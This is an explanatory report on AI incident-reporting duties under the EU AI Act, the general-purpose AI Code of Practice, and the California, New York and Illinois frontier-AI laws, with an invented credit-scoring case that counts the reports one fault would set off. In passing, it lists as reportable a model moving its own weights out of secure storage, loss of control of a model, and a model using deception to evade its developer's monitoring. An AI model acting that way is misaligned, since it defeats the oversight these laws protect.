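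The article sets no deadline in days. It relies on the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49), which, as the European Commission notes in its draft, covers only AI systems, not models. For models, the draft refers providers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way of showing compliance. Most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

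Commitment 9 of the code, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the missing deadlines. They start when the company learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model led to the harm.

| Event | High-risk system (Article 73) | Model with systemic risk (Commitment 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
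| Serious incident that is also a widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | Not a trigger unless it leads to one of the four harms | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

The code's five-day limit covers more than the Act's definition does. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The code covers their theft, even though theft alone does not injure anyone or break any infrastructure. It also covers cases where the model itself moves its weights out of secure storage. A company that has not signed the code could argue that it owes no report until one of the four harms follows.

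The first report gives the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement and the company's response. It also includes the company's recommendations to the authorities. The company must update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. The final report adds an analysis of the cause, including the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguards that failed. It also includes related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. The AI Office would therefore receive this data only as part of a report on a serious incident.

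A laboratory may be the last to learn what its model did inside another company's product. Signatories therefore agree to look for incidents in police reports, news stories, social media posts and research papers. They also agree to tell the companies and people who use their models how to report incidents to the laboratory or the AI Office. The laboratory whose model runs the hiring tool might learn about the applicants over fifty through either route.

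The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm act legal, says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing and that one would expect the form to have a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The draft form for high-risk systems has such a field, but no separate field for the general-purpose model the system is built on. An official who has both forms might not notice that they concern the same failure.

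### The two carve-outs, word by word

Article 73 contains two carve-outs, in paragraphs 9 and 10. Both apply only to high-risk systems, so neither reduces a model provider's duties under Article 55.

Paragraph 9 is limited to "high-risk AI systems referred to in Annex III", which lists high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring or controlling the electricity supply. The carve-out does not cover AI in regulated products.

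The next words are "placed on the market or put into service by providers that are subject to" other EU laws with reporting duties. The other law must therefore bind the provider, not just the customer. An electricity company that builds its own AI system for balancing the grid is a provider under the AI Act and also has to report under NIS2. If it buys the system from a software firm, the firm is the provider, and NIS2 may not apply to it. As paragraph 9 is worded, the firm would then have to file the full set of AI Act reports.

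The other duties must also be "equivalent to those set out in this Regulation". The Act does not define whether equivalence applies to the trigger, deadline, content or addressee, or to all of them. NIS2 requires faster reporting than the AI Act, but its reports go to a cybersecurity authority that may have little interest in how a model reached its decision.

If the carve-out applies, the provider reports only the incidents in point (c), the infringements of fundamental rights, probably because the other laws would not cover them. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that decides which districts lose power during a shortage and cuts off poor ones because it uses a stand-in for household income. A cybersecurity authority would find that nobody had hacked the system and that it had worked as designed. The market surveillance authority would have to pass the report on to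 the bodies that deal with discrimination.

Paragraph 10 covers medical devices and is easier to apply. It names two EU regulations, one on medical devices and one on laboratory tests, so nobody has to decide whether their reporting duties are equivalent to the AI Act's. Whether it applies also depends on the product, not on who provides it. Suppose that software for finding skin cancer missed many tumours, and far more on dark skin. The manufacturer would report the injuries under medical device law and the discrimination under the AI Act. Each member state chooses the authority that receives the second report, and it could choose the one that receives the first.

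The draft guidance says that all of Article 73 applies to lifts and toys, and that a company may have to report the same incident under both the AI Act and the product's own law. Article 73 does not apply to cars, aircraft or ships, because the AI Act leaves most of their regulation to their own laws.

### How the draft guidance reads "equivalent"

In its draft, the European Commission names three laws as equivalent for the purposes of paragraph 9: NIS2, the financial sector's DORA and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The last of these requires operators of essential services, such as water and energy, to report serious disruptions within 24 hours. The draft does not give criteria for deciding whether other laws are equivalent.

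It also reads the carve-out for critical infrastructure more broadly than the Act's words allow. It says that NIS2 and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive cover these sectors, so providers of AI systems for them need to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The software firm that sells a system to the electricity company would therefore benefit from the carve-out, even if neither law bound the firm itself. *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, also describes the rule by sector.

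Under this reading, a company might not have to report a serious incident under either the AI Act or the laws that the carve-out relies on. For example, an AI system controlling gas pressure could let the pressure rise in one street and injure a family without interrupting anyone's supply. The injury is a serious incident under point (a), but the carve-out would remove the duty to report it under the AI Act. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive would not clearly require a report, because the service was not disrupted. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services, so the company could argue that this event did not qualify.

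Two passages of the draft are also hard to reconcile. The earlier one says that an incident reported under NIS2 for severe disruption should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act if an AI system caused it and the disruption is irreversible. It tells providers to send a first report within two days if they don't yet know whether the damage is permanent. But the later passage, on carve-outs, removes the duty to report such disruptions for the systems most likely to cause them. The two-day duty would then apply mainly to other high-risk systems that happen to damage infrastructure.

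The draft's test for finance is whether certain AI systems "are considered financial entities", which presumably means whether their providers are. A bank or insurer that built its own system would report outages under DORA and only infringements of fundamental rights under the AI Act. One of the draft's examples is an insurance tool that infers people's genetic risks from their pharmacy purchases and raises their premiums without their consent, which it could do for years without an outage.

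### Why a data breach still needs its own report

The carve-outs reduce only what companies report under the AI Act. They do not change reporting duties under the GDPR, and Article 2(7) states that the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR, except for certain uses of personal data unrelated to breach reporting.

The opposite argument, that the GDPR is itself an equivalent law and so removes most AI Act reports, is weak. Nearly every provider is subject to the GDPR, so paragraph 9 would limit reports on almost every Annex III system to incidents involving fundamental rights. The duties also differ, because the GDPR requires a report only when a security failure affects personal data.

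The two laws can easily apply to one event. If the hiring tool showed thousands of applicants' health details to other employers, the supermarket, as the controller, would report a data breach to the data protection authority. The software firm would report the same event to the market surveillance authority, because the protection of personal data is a fundamental right. Each company might file its report without knowing what the other had written.

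Freshfields describes these reports as separate processes that can happen at the same time. In its draft, the Commission accepts that Article 73 may overlap with the GDPR, NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act, and says it will explain how they fit together "at a later point".

### The consultation

Article 73 required the Commission to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025. The draft came out nearly eight weeks late, and some of its lists end in empty brackets. The Commission asked for comments by 7 November 2025. Its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) encouraged people to send examples of how the duty interacts with other reporting rules. Two of the five parts of its questionnaire, *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, dealt with this overlap. The AI Office promised a summary of the answers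 that would not quote anyone directly.

While the consultation was open, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported that businesses had broadly criticised the Act's definition of a serious incident, because its vague and undefined terms made it confusing to build reporting procedures. A year earlier, *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) had raised the related problem that different people would struggle to assess the threshold for a serious incident in the same way. The draft's examples answer part of this criticism, but expressions such as "on a large scale" leave much of the judgement to each company.

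No final version of the guidance appears to have been published by early December 2026. The delay matters less than it would have a year earlier, because the EU has since postponed most of the rules the guidance explains.

### What the July 2026 amendments changed

The European Union amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postpones those rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the preamble, the rules were postponed because technical standards were not ready and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

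The regulation also moves machinery to the group of products that the AI Act leaves mostly to their own laws. The draft guidance's example of machinery as a product that might need two reports is therefore out of date. The Commission must add requirements to the EU's machinery law that reflect several AI Act provisions, including Article 73, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. If an industrial robot's AI safety system failed to notice a worker after that, the manufacturer's reporting duty would come from machinery law. How closely that duty will resemble Article 73 depends on what the Commission writes.

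Makers of toys and lifts got less help. The Commission can now limit certain AI Act duties where a product's own law offers equal protection, but only those in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. Incident reporting falls under Article 73, so the Commission cannot use this power to remove duplicate reports.

Under a new Article 75(1a), providers of certain high-risk systems must report to the AI Office instead of the national authorities. The change covers systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both. It also covers AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. It excludes some systems built on a group's own model, including those in regulated products and critical infrastructure and some used by police, border authorities, banks and courts.

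Where a failure of the hiring tool must be reported now depends largely on who made the tool. If an independent software firm builds it on a laboratory's model, the firm reports to the authorities in each country where the incident occurred. If the laboratory had built the tool itself, it would report once, to the AI Office. A candidate-ranking tool that was part of LinkedIn would also come under the AI Office, because LinkedIn is a very large online platform. The supermarket would remain under national supervision in any case, because the AI Office supervises deployers only if they belong to the provider's group.

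This would give the laboratory a limited form of single channel, since its reports about the tool and the underlying model would go to the same office, though still under two articles and on two forms. The people affected may be worse off, however, because the AI Office must pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based, which may not be where the harm occurred. If the laboratory had its European office in Ireland and the tool rejected applicants in Spain, Article 75(1a) would require the AI Office to inform the Irish authority but not the Spanish one. Spain's equality body might still learn of the incident, because the rule on informing such bodies also applies to the AI Office, with the necessary changes.

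The penalty can also differ. The AI Act's list of violations that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover does not include Article 73, so national law decides what the independent software firm would pay for failing to report. The new rules let the AI Office impose fines at the €15 million or 3% level for breaking any applicable provision.

### Whether Article 73 applies yet

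The postponement covers only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, while Article 73 is in Chapter IX. Everything that Article 113 does not list separately has applied since 2 August 2026, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives for the article. On their own, these provisions would mean that the software firm already has to report its hiring tool.

But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk AI systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1 of Chapter III. Until Article 6 applies, no system on the market has that legal status. Someone could object that Annex III, which lists hiring tools, is not part of Chapter III and that companies can already read the list.

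Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to systems put on the market before the high-risk rules start only if their design changes significantly from that date onwards. The Act's bans on certain practices apply regardless. Article 73 is therefore in force but has no practical effect on products already on sale. Every hiring tool on sale in December 2026, for example, is on the market before December 2027, so Article 73 does not cover it, even if one treats Annex III as already in effect. The wording of Article 111(2) is slightly loose because it refers to the date of "Chapter III", parts of which already apply, but the amending regulation's preamble makes clear that it means the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* also refers to a general postponement of "the rules on high-risk AI systems".

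The likely exception is testing. Article 60, which the EU did not postpone, lets companies test Annex III systems on real people before selling them, and requires them to report any serious incident that occurs during the tests, under Article 73. Article 111(2) does not exclude these systems, because they are not yet on the market. If the software firm tested a new hiring tool on real applicants and it rejected everyone over fifty, the firm would probably have to report this now, although it would not have to report the same behaviour in the tool it already sells.

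Many existing tools could also stay outside the Act after December 2027. The exemption covers later copies of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Most software changes often, so how many tools stay exempt will depend largely on which updates count as significant. A provider that wants to keep its exemption has a reason to call each update minor.

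The amendments did not postpone Article 55, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. If the laboratory behind the hiring tool has signed the code and learns that its model led to the rejections, it has 15 days to tell the AI Office. For now, the laboratory may be the only company with a duty to report the rejections, even though it is the furthest from the hiring decisions.

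## A worked example: one faulty credit-scoring system and the reports it sets off

From December 2027, providers of new credit-scoring systems must report serious incidents under the AI Act, in addition to the reports that banks and software companies already have to file. The following case is invented and set in March 2028. It assumes that the laws have not changed since December 2026, that the European Commission has kept the interpretations in its draft guidance, and that the planned single-entry point has not yet opened.

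A Portuguese software firm sells a program that scores loan applicants. It first sold the program in January 2028, so the exemption for older systems does not apply. A small Portuguese bank runs the program on its own servers and uses it for loans in Portugal and, through a branch, in Spain. Nearly 800 people apply each week.

On the morning of Tuesday 7 March the bank installs an update with three faults. The update puts the files of the past year's 40,000 applicants on an open web page and stops the program from scoring anyone for nine hours. It also gives more weight to postcodes, so the bank refuses more people from neighbourhoods where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. The European Commission uses a very similar postcode fault as an example in its draft, but does not work out which reports and deadlines would follow.

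### Tuesday 7 March: the outage and the leak

At 08:00 the program crashes, and the bank can no longer approve loans in either country. Its staff call the software firm at 08:30. The bank then has to decide whether this is a major incident under DORA, the EU's cybersecurity law for finance. An incident that affects a critical service is major if it passes two of several thresholds. This one passes at least two, because it lasts more than two hours and affects two member states.

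The bank classifies the incident as major at 11:00, so its first notification to the Portuguese financial supervisor is due by 15:00, while lending is still down. The notification gives the times of detection and classification, the countries affected and whether the problem came from a supplier. The bank will use the same EU template for its later reports, according to Glama's copy of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302*.

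Luxembourg's bankers' association objects to both thresholds, downtime and geographical spread. *EU Digital Package* (Martovoy, Laurent and Miroshnichenko, 2026), written for the association, argues that neither measures how severe a cyber incident is. This is fair for geographical spread, since a fault is no worse for crossing a border, but less convincing for downtime, because customers who need a loan suffer from the delay whatever caused it.

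At noon a bank engineer finds the open web page. The access logs show that strangers have downloaded the files. Under the GDPR, the bank has until noon on Friday to report the breach to the Portuguese data protection authority. It doesn't have to report separately in Spain because of the GDPR's one-stop shop. The bank must also write to the 40,000 applicants without undue delay, because a fraudster could use details of their incomes and debts.

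The bank immediately tells the software firm about the leak. Because customers install the firm's program on their own computers, the Cyber Resilience Act applies, and the firm has until noon on Wednesday to send an early warning to the Portuguese cyber response team and ENISA. The time limit may instead run from 08:30, since the Act also covers incidents that affect the availability of important functions.

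The leak is probably also a serious incident under the AI Act, as an infringement of rules that protect a fundamental right. The bank must then inform the market surveillance authorities in both countries, by noon on Wednesday under the draft guidance. The software firm must report to the same authorities by 22 March. Either company could argue that nobody has yet shown an infringement, because the EU Court of Justice held in 2023 that a data breach does not by itself prove that a company's security was inadequate. That argument would probably be hard to make, since the update published 40,000 loan files.

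According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, the financial supervisor is normally the market surveillance authority for AI that banks use. Member states can choose another body, as a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu explains. If Portugal keeps the default, its financial supervisor receives a DORA report and an AI Act report from the same bank within a day, on different forms.

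By 16:00 the software firm has a repair ready. The European Commission's text of Article 73 requires a provider to inform the authorities before it alters a system in a way that could affect a later study of the cause. But this rule appears in a paragraph about the investigation that follows a report, so a firm that repaired first and reported later might not break it, even though this would defeat the rule's purpose. It is safer to send both supervisors a short first report and then install the repair.

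Lending resumes at 17:00. The web page is closed, but nobody has noticed the change to postcodes.

### The rest of the week

Three reports on the same update are due within three hours on Friday 10 March. At noon the bank must tell the data protection authority what kind of data leaked, how many people it concerns, what could happen to them and what the bank has done about it. The software firm's fuller notification under the Cyber Resilience Act, on the nature of the fault and the repair, is also due at noon. The bank's second DORA report is due at 15:00. The final reports under DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act are due on 10 April.

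Martovoy and colleagues report that banks spend the most effort on assessing one event under several laws, so filling in the forms may be the easier part. Here the bank's lawyers would have to decide on the first day whether the incident was major under DORA, whether it put applicants at risk under the GDPR, whether that risk was high enough to require letters, and whether the leak was a serious incident under the AI Act. The association represents the companies that bear this burden, but its description fits the example well.

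Under the European Commission's draft, providers should also answer the authorities within 24 hours. If the Portuguese and Spanish supervisors asked different questions, the software firm's engineers might have to answer both sets while still studying the fault.

### April: the refused loans

About 100 of the bank's weekly applicants live in the neighbourhoods that the postcode fault affects. The bank refused about 20 of them each week before the update, and refuses 27 in the week after it. If the true refusal rate were still 20%, chance alone would produce at least 27 refusals in about one week out of eighteen.

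After four weeks the bank has refused 108 of 400 applicants, 28 more than usual. An increase that large would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. The bank sees the figures at its monthly review on Wednesday 5 April. That same day it stops using the program and tells the software firm, and it has until Thursday to inform both supervisors.

The software firm must report by 20 April at the latest. If it confirms on 10 April that the update caused the refusals, it must report immediately. In its report, the firm explains how the fault arose and how it will correct the problem. The bank reports whom it refused and for how long. The AI Act does not require either company to tell the refused applicants about the incident.

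The deadline would be two days if this were a "widespread infringement". Under the definition that the European Commission quotes, the harm must affect people in at least three member states, or in two member states other than, for example, the one where the provider is based. The provider here is Portuguese, so only Spain counts as another member state. If the provider were Irish, Portugal and Spain could both count, and it might have to report the same harm by 7 April.

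### When the bank becomes "aware"

The AI Act does not define when a company becomes "aware" of an incident. Martovoy and colleagues want clearer guidance on the same word in the GDPR, where the event to be reported is usually easier to see. In this case, the company could be said to have become aware on at least three different dates.

The bank had the first week's figures on 14 March. If having the figures counts as knowing about the fault, and if the software firm's time to report runs from when the bank knew, the firm's report was due on 29 March, a week before anyone at the bank looked at the figures. This seems unreasonable. Reporting every suspicious week would also be impractical, because a bank that compared twenty groups of this size would have about one false alarm a week.

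The bank could instead argue that it becomes aware only when its lawyers conclude that the refusals were unlawful. That might take months, because a lender can justify some differences between groups by the applicants' finances.

The most sensible date is probably 5 April, when the bank saw figures that could hardly be due to chance. Similarly, data protection authorities' guidelines treat a company as aware of a breach once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that one has occurred.

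Under this reading, a bank would benefit from not looking at its figures. The European Commission's *Article 26* page shows that deployers must monitor their high-risk systems, but that banks are deemed to do so if they follow the governance rules in financial services law. Those rules are mainly meant to keep banks financially sound, and a system can treat a minority unfairly without costing the bank much money. The exception mentions only monitoring, so the bank probably still has to report any serious incident it finds.

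Article 26 also requires an earlier warning. A deployer must stop using a system and inform the provider and the authority as soon as it has reason to think the system may present a risk. A supervisor could argue that the 27 refusals in the first week were reason enough. The count below assumes that one message on 5 April serves as both the warning and the incident report.

It is also unclear whether the discrimination is large enough to report. The draft covers only infringements "on a large scale". The bank refused 28 more people than usual, but it gave all 400 an unfair score, and the draft does not specify which number matters. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft for focusing on single occurrences. The paper is mainly about AI systems that affect one another, but its criticism also applies to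 this bank, because no single refusal would look like an incident.

Postcodes show only where applicants live. If they were not enough to test for ethnic bias, the bank could use data on ethnicity under Article 4a, which the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added to the AI Act. One condition is that the bank gives no other party access to the data. The bank could therefore send the software firm its test results, but the firm could not check them against the data.

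### Counting the reports

The table counts each report once for each authority or shared platform that receives it, and treats later stages as part of the same report. It leaves out the letters to applicants and the messages between the two companies.

| Event and law | From | To | Due in 2028 | Main content | Reports | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage, DORA | Bank | Portuguese financial supervisor | 7 March, 10 March, 10 April | Services and customers affected, cause | 1 | 0 |
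| Leak, GDPR | Bank | Portuguese data protection authority | 10 March | Whose data, consequences, response | 1 | 0 |
| Security fault, Cyber Resilience Act | Software firm | Portuguese cyber response team and ENISA | 8 March, 10 March, 10 April | Faulty product, repair | 1 | 0 |
| Leak, AI Act | Bank | Financial supervisors in both countries | 8 March | Leak and the bank's response | 2 | 2 |
| Leak, AI Act | Software firm | Financial supervisors in both countries | 22 March | How the system caused the leak | 2 | 2 |
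| Discrimination, AI Act | Bank | Financial supervisors in both countries | 6 April | Refusals, end of use | 2 | 1 |
| Discrimination, AI Act | Software firm | Financial supervisors in both countries | 20 April | How the system caused the refusals, correction | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | | | | 11 | 6 |

Five of the eleven reports must contain substantially different facts. The other six are duplicates. Four of these are second copies for Spain, which would differ from the Portuguese ones mainly in the local figures. The other two are the Portuguese AI Act reports on the leak. The bank's report largely repeats what it told the data protection authority, and the software firm's repeats its report under the Cyber Resilience Act. Most of the duplication therefore comes from the AI Act's rule that companies report in every country where the incident occurred, not from a clash between laws.

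The total would fall to seven if the leak did not count as a serious incident under the AI Act, or if the authorities treated the leak and the discrimination as one incident because one update caused both. In the second case, the companies could add the discrimination to their earlier reports. Article 73 does not settle which approach is right.

Martovoy and colleagues propose that a bank's DORA report should also count as its report under the Cyber Resilience Act. This would help a bank that publishes its own app. It would probably not reduce the number of reports in this case, because the bank must file one and the software firm must file the other.

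### Changing one fact at a time

**If the bank built the system itself**, it is both provider and deployer, so it presumably files one AI Act report per event in each country instead of two. The Cyber Resilience Act no longer applies, because nobody has put the program on the market. The total falls from eleven reports to six.

The carve-out for providers with equivalent duties under other laws does not contribute to this fall. It applies to the bank, which is subject to DORA, but the bank must still report under the AI Act any incident that concerns fundamental rights, as both the leak and the discrimination do. *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes the carve-out as covering all AI systems in financial services. That wider scope would change nothing here, for the same reason. The carve-out would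 matter if the update had permanently destroyed the bank's loan records and this counted as an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The bank would then report the loss under DORA but not under the AI Act.

**If no data leaked**, the GDPR report and the four AI Act reports on the leak are no longer required, which leaves six. The outage is still a major incident under DORA. The software firm's report under the Cyber Resilience Act is required only if a crash alone counts as a severe security incident. Otherwise, five reports remain.

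**The system runs on the same provider's general-purpose model.** Suppose the software firm also developed the model, the model has systemic risk, and the fault with postcodes lies in the model. The firm then sends its AI Act reports on the system to the AI Office instead of the two financial supervisors, which removes two reports. It also owes the AI Office a report on the model, which largely repeats its report on the discrimination, for a total of ten reports.

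The European Parliament and Council left AI systems provided by financial institutions under national supervision, but that rule doesn't apply here because the bank only uses the system. The bank's own reports still go to the supervisors in both countries, so the Spanish supervisor would learn about the refusals. It might not receive the software firm's explanation, because the AI Office only has to pass that to Portugal.

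**The product is a medical device.** In this version, the same firm sells software that ranks patients for urgent scans, and a hospital group uses it in both countries. The update exposes 40,000 patients' records, ranks patients from an ethnic minority too low and stops working for nine hours. The example is set in October 2028 because the AI Act's rules for medical devices start only in August of that year.

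The manufacturer reports the possible injuries to the device authority in each country. The hospitals report the outage under NIS2 in each country, if it is severe enough, and the leak under the GDPR. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices. All eight AI Act reports are still required, because the carve-out for medical devices removes the manufacturer's duty to report the injuries a second time but keeps the duty to report on fundamental rights. The total is thirteen reports. In March 2028 it would have been five, none of them specifically about the discrimination.

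| Version | Reports | Different facts | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Bank built the system | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| No data leaked | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Same provider's model | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Medical device | 13 | 6 | 7 |

### The same fault in California

Suppose instead that an American bank uses the program and that all 40,000 applicants live in California. The bank would have to tell its federal regulator about the outage within 36 hours if it disrupted the bank's services seriously enough. Nine hours without new loans might not be enough if customers could still pay bills and withdraw money. Under federal guidance, the bank should also tell the regulator about the leak, and it could report both in one phone call.

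California's breach law applies if the files contain social security numbers, as loan applications often do, and the bank then has 30 days to notify the applicants. Because more than 500 Californians are affected, it must also send the state's attorney general a sample of the notice within 15 days of notifying the applicants. The bank therefore reports to two authorities, whereas the two companies owe eleven reports in the EU.

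California's SB 53 does not apply because it covers developers of frontier models, and the credit-scoring program is not a frontier model. Even if the program ran on one, leaked loan files and unfair refusals would not be critical safety incidents, which the law limits to much rarer events, such as a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model.

Neither of the two American reports covers the discrimination. Federal law forbids racial discrimination in lending, but a bank that discovers it in its own figures has no general duty to report it promptly. Mortgages are a partial exception, because many lenders must send the government data each year on applicants' race and which loans they refused. Most of these lenders would not have to file their March 2028 data until March 2029.

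## American state laws and SB 53's deference to a federal standard, 2025 to 2026

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires only companies that train the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to Cal OES, the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois have passed laws that define these incidents the same way and take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws have a deference clause, under which a company could meet its state reporting duty by following a federal reporting standard instead. Congress has not yet created such a standard, and two proposals from 2026 would override the state laws rather than rely on these clauses.

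### What developers must report in California

SB 53 covers "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the one the AI Act uses for models with systemic risk. A model trained with less computation is not covered, however capable it is. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

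Any company that has trained a frontier model, or has started to, must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised changing or copying of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has become real
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

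Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

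These thresholds produce some odd results. A laboratory that lost control of a model would have to report it if someone broke a wrist as a result, because any bodily injury is enough. It would not have to report a cyberattack by an unsupervised model that did $900 million of damage but injured nobody, unless the model had also deceived its developer. If thieves copied a model's weights, the laboratory would not have to report it until someone was hurt as a result, and it might never find out about the injury.

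Earlier versions of the bill covered more incidents. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, the bill's sponsors addressed opponents' concerns partly by limiting some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. SB 53's whistleblower protections still use a broader definition, which includes the theft of model weights even if it leads only to property damage. However, that definition helps determine which employees the law protects, not what their employer must report.

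The developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which could be the police or a public safety agency rather than Cal OES. The law does not clearly state whether the 24-hour notice replaces the 15-day report. A cautious company would send both, so one incident could lead to two reports in California alone.

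The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The law doesn't require the company to explain the cause or how it will prevent a repeat. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public.

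The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES and the state's attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The law doesn't require them to share anything in full. The public will have to rely mainly on a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. So few companies train frontier models that the summary may have to be vague. If Cal OES had reviewed only one incident in 2026, almost any useful detail could identify the company.

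Only the attorney general can sue over a missing report, and can seek up to $1 million per violation. This penalty applies only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A start-up with little revenue that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report but does not face the penalty.

### The deference clause, step by step

The deference clause is in subdivisions (h) to (j) of section 22757.13, the section on incident reports. It applies only if Cal OES first adopts regulations that designate one or more federal laws, regulations or guidance documents. Under the clause, Cal OES "may" adopt such regulations, so a company cannot insist that it do so.

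A federal standard qualifies only if its requirements for reporting critical safety incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not define "substantially equivalent", so if a federal rule had a shorter deadline but covered fewer kinds of incident, Cal OES would have to decide whether the one made up for the other. The AI Act's carve-out for companies with "equivalent" duties is just as vague, but each company has to interpret that word for itself, whereas Cal OES would publish its decision in a regulation that every company could rely on.

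The federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California, so Cal OES might not learn of an incident that a company had reported to a federal agency. Cal OES's yearly summary would then omit the incident, because the summary covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed.

Once Cal OES has designated a federal standard, a developer that wants to use it must declare that intent to Cal OES. Meeting the standard then counts as complying with section 22757.13, including its 24-hour notice requirement. The developer's duties under other sections remain. For example, a large developer must still publish a safety framework and regularly send Cal OES summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

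A developer that has made this declaration and then fails to meet the federal standard violates California law. The attorney general could therefore sue a large developer for missing a federal deadline, even if the federal agency had decided to overlook it. Federal agencies usually cannot enforce guidance documents, but a company that chose to rely on one would make it binding on itself in California.

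The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the designation. Cal OES must revoke it if the federal standard no longer passes the two tests. If a new administration weakened the federal rule enough to fail them, California's own duty would return once Cal OES revoked the designation, but SB 53 sets no deadline for doing so.

Cal OES does not appear to have designated any standard by early December 2026. Its reporting page mentioned none in May, and there are few federal standards it could designate. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Congress had yet to pass a federal AI law in mid-October. The White House set up a voluntary framework in June 2026, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes as a way for developers to share models with the government before release. Because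 this framework covers testing before release rather than reporting what a model does afterwards, it would probably fail the equivalence test.

### New York and Illinois

New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed California's 15-day reporting deadline and wanted companies to report only incidents that had definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators accepted most of California's language but won a 72-hour deadline, which also applies when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

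The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same four kinds of incident as SB 53. Reports go to an office within the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. The office can also require more information by rule, such as details of what happened after an incident, so New York's reporting duty could grow without a new law.

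Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Illinois was the third state to pass such a law and the first to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act also uses the four kinds of incident and the 72-hour limit. Companies must send each report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

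| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 (audits from 2028) |
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Same | Same |
| Clock | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Clock if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
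| Addressee | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| First yearly summary | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
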